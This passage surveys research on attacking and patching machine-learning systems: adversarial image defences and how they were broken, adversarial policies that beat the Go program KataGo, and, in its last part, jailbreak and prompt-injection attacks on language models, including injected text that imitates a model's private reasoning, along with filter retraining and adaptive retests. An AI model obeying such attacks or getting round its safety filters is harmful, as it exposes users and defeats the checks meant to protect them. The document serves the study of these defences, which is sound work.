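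Distillation cut the success rate of the attack Papernot and colleagues tried from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They attributed the drop to smaller gradients. Distillation could shrink gradients by a factor of 10^30, which in hindsight was a warning sign.

Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) fooled the distilled network on 96.4% of digits in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They used a standard attack with three small changes, one of which was to shrink the scores again before the conversion. In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stopped a second existing method, the fast gradient sign attack. The two results are compatible because distillation did stop existing attacks, which is all that a static evaluation can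 show.

A longer study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), explained what had gone wrong. At a temperature of 100, the second network learns scores roughly 100 times larger than usual. Without the division by temperature, the winning label's probability is so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks avoided this problem and succeeded on every image they tried, on both sets of images and under three measures of the size of a change. In most of these tests, the attacks needed somewhat larger changes than against an ordinary network. The fast gradient sign attack still failed after Carlini and Wagner rescaled the scores, and they could not explain why.

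Papernot's team later extended the method to deal with its numerical instabilities, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). More often, after a defence was broken, a different team proposed one based on a different idea.

### Seven of nine, then thirteen of thirteen

By early 2018, researchers routinely tested new defences against repeated-step attacks such as PGD. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker who knows the whole network, but none had a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set.

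Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the value usually leaves the row as it was, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forwards but substituted a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. The same method worked on PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each picture before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper had dismissed an attack on the whole system, partly on the expectation that the gradient would vanish over so many steps.

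Another defence resized each picture by a random amount and added random padding. Its designers had tested it against an attack that accounted for a small, fixed set of these changes, and called a broader attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples of the resizing, which reduced accuracy to zero.

Researchers learned from this to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they chose thirteen recent defences that covered a range of ideas, they got past every one with well-known techniques.

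| Defence | Images | Reported accuracy under attack | After a stronger attack | Who retested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
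| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble diversity | CIFAR-10 | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference | CIFAR-10 | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |

(ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The limit on each change was about 0.031 throughout, except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.)

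Some of the mistakes were ordinary, as with ensemble diversity, a defence that combines several networks and trains them to differ in how they rank the wrong labels. The original evaluation ran its attacks for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues started from the defence's original code and tripled the step size, which cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and with three attempts per image to 7%. They then broke the defence completely with a different method, which starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original.

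One of the thirteen defences was effectively a patch for an earlier detector, which rejected pictures whose classification changed too much under random noise. Attackers had beaten that detector. The newer version added a second check that would have stopped the earlier attack, rejecting any picture that takes too many steps to push into another category. Tramèr and colleagues made a strong adversarial image, then searched along the line between it and the original photograph and often found a point that passed both checks.

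Tramèr and colleagues do not say that the ideas behind the thirteen defences are worthless. Mixup inference, which blends each picture with others before classifying it, ended up almost exactly as accurate as its underlying network alone. The thirteen were not a random sample, but Schwinn and colleagues describe the wider field similarly. They report that later tests exposed most of the new heuristic defences, often with attacks that already existed when the defence came out.

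The warnings did not end the problem. In his talk, Carlini demonstrates an attack on a defence published that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences. The classifier is 92% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. When he ran the paper's own attack on a subset of them, accuracy rose to 100%, though a working attack should lower it. He then changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. In an interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, he said that a defence from that conference had taken him an hour or two to break.

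### Training on the attacks

Two of the nine ICLR defences did stand up in 2018, and both train the network on adversarial images. Mądry and colleagues, who developed the stronger of the two, write the developer's task as a minimisation with the attacker's maximisation inside it:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This method, adversarial training, can cycle without converging when used with Balcan and colleagues' linear classifiers. In the version used here, PGD generates new attacks for each batch of training images, and Mądry and colleagues found that this works in practice if the network is large enough.

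If the inner maximum were close to zero for a picture, no permitted change would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used to find one. The training therefore targets every change within the limit rather than a list of known images. But PGD only approximates the true maximum, and nobody can rule out a rare, much worse change that it misses. Mądry and colleagues found no such change in the 100,000 restarts on the images they tested.

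Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. They released the code and invited other researchers to break the network. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack and could not refute the claim. Several defences in the table had started with higher accuracy.

The claim probably lasted because adversarial training leaves the gradient usable. Ordinary gradient-based attacks sometimes succeed against the network, so their failures are evidence that it is robust. Mądry and colleagues had also run the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend for spotting a masked gradient. One is to remove the limit on how much the attacker can change the image, which should reduce any classifier's accuracy to 0%. Another is to try an attack that has no access to the network's internals, which should never do better than one that does.

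Adding a masking defence to adversarial training made networks less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training ended at 30% accuracy under attack, below adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training had been too weak to find the images most useful for training. The k-Winners-Take-All defence, which keeps only the largest signals in each layer and deliberately destroys the gradient, reduced robustness even more.

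Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of image change used in training, scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes.

### Proofs that no attack exists

A defence that stops one attack may still fail against a better one. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label of a given picture. Most methods of proof don't work on large networks, but randomised smoothing does. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out exactly how much protection it gives in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

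The method adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the label that comes up most often. Let p_A be the probability of the winning label under the noise, p_B the probability of the runner-up and σ the strength of the noise. The answer stays the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, so a single pixel can change a lot if the others barely change. With σ = 0.5 and two possible labels, R is about 0.64 if the more common label comes up 90% of the time, and about 1.16 if it comes up 99% of the time.

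Moving the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, so after a small move the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues identify the classifier that would lose the most votes from such a move, and show that even this one keeps its majority until the move reaches R. The proof doesn't depend on gradients or on how the classifier works, so a masked gradient cannot inflate the result. However, a developer has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with very high probability but not with certainty.

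The certified region is small. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 49% of pictures against changes of up to 0.5, and for 12% against changes of up to 3. The classifier that achieved the 12% labels only 44% of unaltered pictures correctly. Shifting 1,000 values by 8 each is a change of about 1. Shifting every value in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph by 8 is a change of about 12, far outside these guarantees.

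Attackers have fooled certified classifiers too. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) gives the "Shadow Attack" as an example. Because the theorem holds, such an attack has to work outside its conditions, for instance by making a larger change that people still don't notice.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Schwinn and colleagues say the gap between the two is still significant, so for most classifiers the number people quote is the upper bound.

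### A shared test

Much of the argument about individual defences ended once researchers agreed on a common attack. AutoAttack, introduced in 2020, runs several attacks against a classifier and counts a picture as safe only if they all fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test of adversarial robustness.

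The choice of attacks addresses the failures of earlier years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the four attacks in the standard version. Two are forms of PGD that set their own step size, so a tester cannot weaken them by choosing a bad one. Another, Square Attack, tries random changes without using the gradient, which helps it expose gradient masking.

Researchers now report much smaller discrepancies than a few years earlier, when a retest could lower a published result by 50 percentage points. The *Sensitivity* paper notes that its accuracy figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's because it tested on a quarter of the usual images.

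Progress on the problem itself has been slow. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench at the 8/255 limit, with listed robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. The best of these dates from 2023, and the *Sensitivity* paper placed it fifth on the leaderboard in June 2026. A model from Bartoldson and colleagues was first, so the record is above 70.69%, but only four entries had overtaken the 2023 model in about three years. In his talk, Carlini had already described a plateau after 2020.

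On ImageNet, where researchers usually halve the limit to 4/255, the robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) are 26% to 64% accurate under attack. They label 50% to 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with almost 94% for the best undefended model. Even on CIFAR-10, robust models score about 5 to 8 percentage points lower on unaltered pictures than undefended models of the same design.

These figures do little to deter attackers. In the interview, Carlini says that to an attacker, 70% robust accuracy means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". If the four attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 76% of the time.

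A fixed set of attacks can miss flaws in a new defence. Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each new defence may fail in a new way. AutoAttack had been available for about four years when Carlini broke the defence in his demonstration. Its scores are most trustworthy for adversarially trained networks, whose gradients behave normally. When an unfamiliar kind of defence scores well, someone still needs to attack it by hand.

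### Easy to stop, impossible to patch

Adversarial images don't fit well with the claim that patchability explains false security. Taken literally, they are very patchable, since a developer can easily store one image with its correct label without harming any other use. But the patch blocks almost nothing beyond that image, and the attacker can produce a replacement within minutes. No developer can make a classifier safer one image at a time, so these attacks are unpatchable in practice.

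The claim therefore predicts an early verdict that lasts. Instead, between 2015 and 2020, defence after defence looked strong when published and failed when somebody attacked it properly. The claim also fails if read literally, because none of the broken defences in the table worked by storing discovered images, so the ease of storing them cannot have caused the false security.

The ease of patching attack methods, rather than single attacks, explains some of the failures but not the exceptions. Masking a gradient takes little effort and stops PGD, which led to a false sense of security. The detector with two checks also fits this explanation well. But adversarial training and thermometer encoding, two defences from the same conference, faced the same images, perturbation limit and attack methods, and only adversarial training lasted. Patchability was the same for both, so it can't account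 for the difference. A supporter who offers this explanation is also switching the unit from single attacks to methods after the result is known.

The quality of the testing explains more. Most of the defences that collapsed had been tested with attacks that ran for too few steps, followed a useless gradient or ignored the defence's randomness, and their designers could have corrected most of these faults with existing tools. By 2020 nearly all designers were using adaptive attacks, as they had been told to, but their testing was still inadequate. Designers have a strong incentive to stop looking once their own attack fails, and it usually took someone who wanted to break a defence to find out how robust it was. Outsiders could do this because the limit on the attacker was precise, success was easy to measure, and they could obtain the code and often the trained network.

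## Go programs: nine rounds of attack and repair

With image classifiers, one team usually built a defence and another broke it. Research on Go gives a more controlled test, because the same researchers attacked and repaired a program for nine rounds, and every game ended in a win or a loss.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. When a player fills the last empty point next to a connected group of enemy stones, the whole group comes off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

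KataGo is a superhuman Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network, which learned by playing against itself, suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search then looks ahead through the moves that could follow. More search makes KataGo stronger, so a win rate against it means little without the number of search steps KataGo used per move.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

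In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it had no access to the weights.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues patched this by hand with a rule that forbids KataGo from passing until passing can no longer change the result. The patched program was about as strong as before, and the rule stopped every attack of this kind, because a pass is a single move that a programmer can forbid. When they retrained the attacker, it found a different weakness.

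*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project site, describes this second method, the cyclic attack. The attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo can surround it. KataGo does so, and its stones form a closed ring. The attacker then builds a wall around the outside of the ring. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere, and its estimate of its own chances stays high even after the ring is beyond saving. The attacker then fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures it.

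The cyclic attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo took ten million search steps per move. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. The same attack worked on several other superhuman programs without retraining, and human experts learned to carry it out by hand.

### Why Go should favour the defender

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to repair this weakness. They had good reasons to expect success, one being that the program was much stronger than any human player. They rated one defended version at about 5,017 on a standard scale, when the best human rating was 3,877.

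The attacker also has few options. On each turn it can only pass or play on one of at most 361 points, whereas attacks on image and text models can alter pixels or invent new wording. Success is easy to define, and a program that resists attack is playing better Go, so robustness need not reduce ordinary strength as it does with images. The researchers also knew which weakness to start with, and people can explain it to a beginner.

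### Training on the known attack

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun to patch the program against the cyclic attack. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games started from handwritten positions based on the attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo without search was beating the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

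Tseng and colleagues report that the original attacker's win rate against the defended program fell to 0%. When they retrained the attacker against that program, the rate rose to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. They don't say how much search KataGo used for the 92% figure. With 4,096 search steps per move, retrained cyclic attackers won 65% of games against the December 2023 version and 75% against the May 2024 version. The compute counted for the defence includes nearly all the compute KataGo's contributors had ever used to train it to play Go. The 8% figure therefore shows that attacking a superhuman program takes much less compute than building one, but not that attacking takes less compute than patching.

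A separate attacker, which started from an early, less specialised version of the original, found a weakness unrelated to rings. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains this "gift attack". KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, and the attacker captures them. KataGo then tries to recapture, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position. The attacker takes the key point and saves a group that was effectively dead. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the forbidden moves. The gift attack still won 91% of games when KataGo took 512 steps per move.

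In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 V100 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day) to retrain an older cyclic attacker. The retrained attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of games against the May version at 65,536 steps per move.

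### Nine rounds

Wu's patches were a secondary part of a project to make KataGo stronger, so Tseng and colleagues also ran their own arms race. In each round, they trained the defending program until it beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker until it could win again or the computing budget for that round ran out. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

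Each patch worked quickly, and with 256 search steps the defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on. Earlier patches also held, since the final program beat all nine attackers it had trained against, including the original cyclic one. It had none of the relapses that Balcan and colleagues proved possible for simple classifiers, probably because its training data still included games from every earlier round, which the researchers say they had not planned.

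The final program still lost to attackers it had not trained on. The last attacker in the series won 42% of games against it at 65,536 steps per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended program and won 81% of games at 512 steps per move.

The patches needed far less compute than the attacks, 282 GPU-days against 5,114 over all nine rounds. In the fourth round, the defender needed 8 GPU-days and the attacker 1,195. The patches also weakened the program somewhat. The undefended KataGo won 66% of games against the final program when both took 4,096 steps, though the final program was still far stronger than any person.

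So patches that took little effort and kept working did not use up the supply of attacks. But nine rounds is a short race, and the defender learned little from some of them. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against a defender using as few as 16 search steps, probably because they had got stuck refining a weak strategy. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a much larger collection of attacks might still produce a robust program, and that the resources needed to find those attacks held them back.

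### One weakness to a person, many to the network

The attackers in the series all captured a ring, but they differed in how they set it up. One built a very large group inside the ring, while others kept the inside group small. Some first claimed territory of their own and let the defender invade it, and the invasion cut off the inside group and closed the ring. To a person these are minor variations, and the answer to all of them is to capture the inside group in time. Tseng and colleagues say that someone who knows how to beat one variant would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

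The network did not learn that general answer. Each patch stopped an attacker that could produce any number of games, but it didn't stop every variant in that attacker's family. The advantage of patching whole families disappears if a defense against one variant doesn't carry over to the others.

The patches gave some protection against an attacker designed for another target. A cyclic attacker trained against the December 2023 KataGo won only 5% of its games against the nine-round program, which had never played it before. But the patches did not stop an attacker trained against the nine-round program itself.

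Wu had suggested that the weakness came from the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues checked this with a vision transformer, in which every layer can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained one from scratch through self-play until it could win two out of three games against professionals.

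The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 search steps per move, so testing with that attacker alone would have made the new design look almost immune. The retrained attacker won 78%, even though the transformer used 65,536 search steps per move. In a position on a small 11-by-11 board that Black should win, the transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

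*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result for a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs. The team played 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The original attacker beat their convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the mixed one in 23.91%. But they did not retrain the attacker against the mixed network, and retraining made a large difference against the pure transformer. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, since a program that only meets its own style has little reason to explore strange positions such as rings.

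Patches in Go were easy to make and kept failing, yet they led to very little false security, which is evidence against the idea that easy patching causes it. Wu said in 2023 only that KataGo should now be "partially resistant" to the attack. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against their own defences before publishing them, and found that none of the defences worked.

### Did attacks become dearer?

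Attackers did find it harder to win against a defended program that searched deeply.

| Defended program | Attacker | Wins with less search | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any cyclic defence | Original cyclic attacker | 97% at 4,096 steps | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attacker with the larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
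| Nine-round program | Last attacker in the series | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round program | Fresh attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Nine-round program | Second fresh attacker | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

(The figures are from Tseng and colleagues, except for the top row, which they take from Wang and colleagues.)

The two fresh attackers are the best evidence that attacks became harder. Both collapsed when KataGo searched for 4,096 steps, and further training no longer helped, whereas the original attacker had gone on to win at that search length and far beyond it. The gift attack also weakens once KataGo searches for more than about 1,000 steps, because the damage comes only a few moves after the mistake and a longer search finds it. In a cyclic attack, the attacker may capture the ring many moves after the decisive error.

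Nine rounds of patching did not make the program harder to beat at low search. The first fresh attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 search steps after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. A stalled attacker does not prove that the defence is secure at high search, because the original attacker also seemed stuck for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly hit on a winning method. The last attacker in the series can still beat the nine-round program at 65,536 search steps.

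The compute needed to train an attacker also matters less once somebody has published its games. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the records and then played several of the attacks by hand. One took him more than 20 attempts against the December 2023 KataGo at 512 steps. With the larger ring, he beat the same version at 4,096 steps on his third attempt, and he also beat the transformer at 65,536. An attack that takes thousands of GPU-days to discover may take the next person an afternoon to reproduce, so the compute needed for discovery isn't enough to deter people from using it.

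### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has changed a great deal since these experiments. Its news page lists a larger network in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack, and a still larger one in April 2026. Its developers have since added transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that these networks misread complicated fights less often, but it doesn't mention cyclic attacks.

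KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes patching of particular blind spots as ongoing through 2025, and notes that neural networks for Go are still weak in positions with very large groups. Rings are often large groups, so this weakly suggests that the problem remains.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but the result has little bearing on the question. He started with a two-stone advantage. The deciding game was mostly a quiet contest over territory, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

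No published study appears to have trained an attacker against the newer networks. Patching failed for every version that researchers have seriously attacked, but the latest of those dates from May 2024. The transformer result casts doubt on whether a new architecture alone has solved the problem. However, that transformer had only 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one would do better.

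## Jailbreaks: experiments in patching after a few examples

Anyone who plays against an old copy of KataGo can still use the attacks that later versions resist. By contrast, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can protect all its users at once, because every prompt passes through its computers. Once it knows about a jailbreak, it can block the prompt, retrain a filter or update the model, often within hours. This makes fixing a single jailbreak the clearest case of cheap patching in machine learning.

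Blocking a jailbreak's exact wording takes minutes but stops almost nothing else. Retraining the main model might stop a whole type of attack, but Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that this is slow and expensive for a leading model, so its safety training is often months behind the newest jailbreaks. A developer can retrain a classifier safeguard much more often because it is small and separate from the main model. Most experiments on quick patching therefore update the classifier.

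### One example, a thousand variants

A filter that trains on a single jailbreak may learn only the wording of that prompt. To avoid this, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, gave a language model one successful jailbreak and had it write prompts in the same style for many other harmful requests. They then trained the filter on these variants, about 1,000 attempts for each type of attack, together with ordinary harmless queries.

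This was the first systematic test of how well a patch generalizes when the defender has seen only a few examples of an attack. It covered six attack strategies. In one, a second language model keeps rewording a request until it works. Another encodes the request, and another leads up to a forbidden topic over several turns of conversation. For each strategy, the researchers also prepared a modified version that the defender never saw, such as one that used a different encoding. They protected three language models, GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight ones, with a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the model.

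Retraining the filter worked best of the five patching methods tested. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and of attacks using modified versions by a factor of more than 15. Text-matching rules written by a language model also did well against the original strategies, but lost more of their effect against the modified versions.

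Much of the improvement came from the variants. When the filter was trained only on the original examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, counting both original and modified strategies. With the full set of variants, about 1.3% did. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less reliably. A developer can therefore extend a patch well beyond the discovered prompt with little more than some extra computing.

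The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless queries than before. The increase might be larger on other harmless queries, because those in the test came from the same collection as those in training. Peng and colleagues say this shared source probably explains part of the result.

The results on modified attacks show that the patch generalizes beyond the examples the filter has seen, but the researchers chose these attacks in advance, and nobody designed them to defeat the patched filter. The evaluation is therefore static by the definition used here, though harder than replaying old prompts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might find ways to exploit it, and they leave that question open.

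### When a quick response is quick enough

Even a perfect patch comes after at least one successful attack. Peng and colleagues consider this acceptable only if the developer notices the jailbreak before malicious users do much with it, and can test and release an update quickly. Paying people to report jailbreaks may help the developer notice them in time. Peng and colleagues' benchmark assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it.

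The remaining condition is that a single failure does little damage, and the developer has much less control over this. If one answer could directly cause a catastrophe, patching the next day is too late. Quick patching helps more when the attacker needs a long series of answers, or when people try a jailbreak on something mild, such as making the model swear, before they use it for anything dangerous.

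Attacks are easier to notice when people keep using similar ones. Piet and colleagues assembled a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. For part of the dataset, they simulated the spread of jailbreaks by drawing them from a public website in proportion to users' votes. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

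Weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. Nobody labelled any new data. The detector classified each week's prompts, and the researchers then retrained it as if all its answers were correct. This worked because new jailbreaks looked enough like old ones for the detector to recognise most of them and learn from the differences.

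Completely new kinds of jailbreak break that chain. To catch them, Piet and colleagues built a second tool that separates the jailbreak from the harmful request inside it, tries the jailbreak on other harmful requests, and checks whether a model answers. This tool missed more attacks overall than the detector but caught some that the detector missed. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to get round it, so their results apply to people who copy jailbreaks from a website and provide little evidence about determined attackers.

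### Six rounds on live traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process that the security company Sangfor has used for its commercial filter since April 2026. Staff confirm that a new kind of attack is getting through and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless, and the system checks these and retrains the filter. A round takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

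The published results cover six rounds, three on jailbreak techniques and three on harmful topics that the filter had not covered. The score, out of 100, falls when the filter misses attacks or blocks harmless prompts. On requests rewritten in classical Chinese, the first patch raised the score from 73 to 97, and after five more rounds it was 96. The filter kept its earlier patches because each round starts again from the same base model and trains on data kept from every earlier round. The nine-round Go program probably kept its patches for the same reason.

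The patches also helped against other attacks of the same type, but much less against different types. For each of the three jailbreak techniques, the final filter scored between 92 and 97 on attacks that Ming and colleagues reproduced from published research and kept out of training. But the score on requests disguised in mathematical notation rose only from 58 to 69 over the first five rounds, none of which targeted them. It rose to 97 after the sixth round, which targeted such requests.

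A patch can also make a filter block fewer harmless prompts. Before the round on role-play, the filter caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. Afterwards, it caught about the same share of harmful prompts and blocked fewer than 2% of harmless ones, because it had learned from the harmless half of the training data that role-play by itself is not an attack.

These tests used customer traffic and published attacks. They support the claims about speed and retention, but nobody tried to design a new attack against the latest filter.

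### Training an attacker as well

Developers can search for new jailbreaks before users find them. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to attack another and retrained the defender on the attacks that worked. The attacker began with strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten research papers, then learned from its own successes and failures. The defender already had a protection called Circuit Breakers, meant to stop a model from producing harmful output at all.

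After its first round of training, the attacker succeeded on 73 of 100 harmful requests it had not trained on, with eight tries at each. Retraining the defender cut this to 4%. The attacker then improved to 9%, and a second retraining lowered that only to 7%. Fictional scenes and role-play made up about a quarter of the attacker's successful strategies in the first round, the largest category, but less than 5% in the second, when abstract technical language and indirect questions were more common.

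In this design, each side stays fixed while the other trains. An attacker that has found one reliable trick against a fixed defender gains little by finding another. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both sides and learns from both at once. Its attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

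OpenAI has done this on a far larger scale, mostly against prompt injection. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker alongside many defending models, using about as much compute as one of OpenAI's large post-training runs. In smaller experiments with the same method, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy, fell as the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next one. With only one defender, attackers tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks.

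OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. In one family of attacks, the injected text imitates the model's private reasoning so that the model treats it as its own. In one test of these attacks, GPT-5.1, which had no such training, resisted 5.2%, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. When GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and refine its attacks, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.

That last result comes from an adaptive attacker, so it is stronger evidence than a replay of old attacks. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and a different attacker might do better. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests using types of task and especially strong attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is "far from solved", and that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content.

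### Repairs inside the model

PatchBench tested four patching methods that steer a model's internal signals and differ in how selective they are. The simplest, AST, pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt. CAST does so only when the signals match a certain pattern, AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push according to how harmful the prompt seems, and AlphaSteer learns limits meant to protect normal use.

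Selective steering can work well. On a small Qwen model, AlphaSteer raised the refusal rate for the jailbreaks and their harmful variants from 40% to 93%, while the share of similar harmless prompts that the model answered fell only from 99% to 94%. On a Mistral model, AlphaSteer barely changed how often the model answered similar harmless prompts, but the score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by ten points. The Gemma model had shown the reverse pattern with CAST, so a developer needs to run both tests.

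With AlphaSteer, most of the harmless prompts that a Llama model refused shared the jailbreak's structure rather than its alarming words, so the model had apparently learned to refuse prompts based on how they were structured. Canesse and colleagues tested the prompts close to each jailbreak separately. They leave for later work whether the damage from many repairs adds up and whether repairs interfere with one another, which a company with hundreds of jailbreaks to fix would also need to know.

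Retraining can also make a model worse in ways that its average score doesn't show. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the defender's average score over eleven tests of ordinary ability hardly changed, but its score on maths word problems fell from 75% to 68%. A large gain on one programming test helped to keep the average up.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but the researchers got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

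The automated attacks generate a prompt, send it to the defended system, score the response and try again. For some defences, the researchers also trained the attacking model on its scores. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every defence they faced.

Of the twelve defences, the three closest to patching train a model on known or generated attacks. Circuit Breakers, the protection that Wang and colleagues started from, failed against 100% of the adaptive attacks. Peng and colleagues had already noted that people publicly broke it within hours of its release. The reported success rate for attackers against MetaSecAlign was 2%, and the new attack raised it to 96%. StruQ failed in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues compare these results to image classifiers, where only generating new attacks during training gave real protection.

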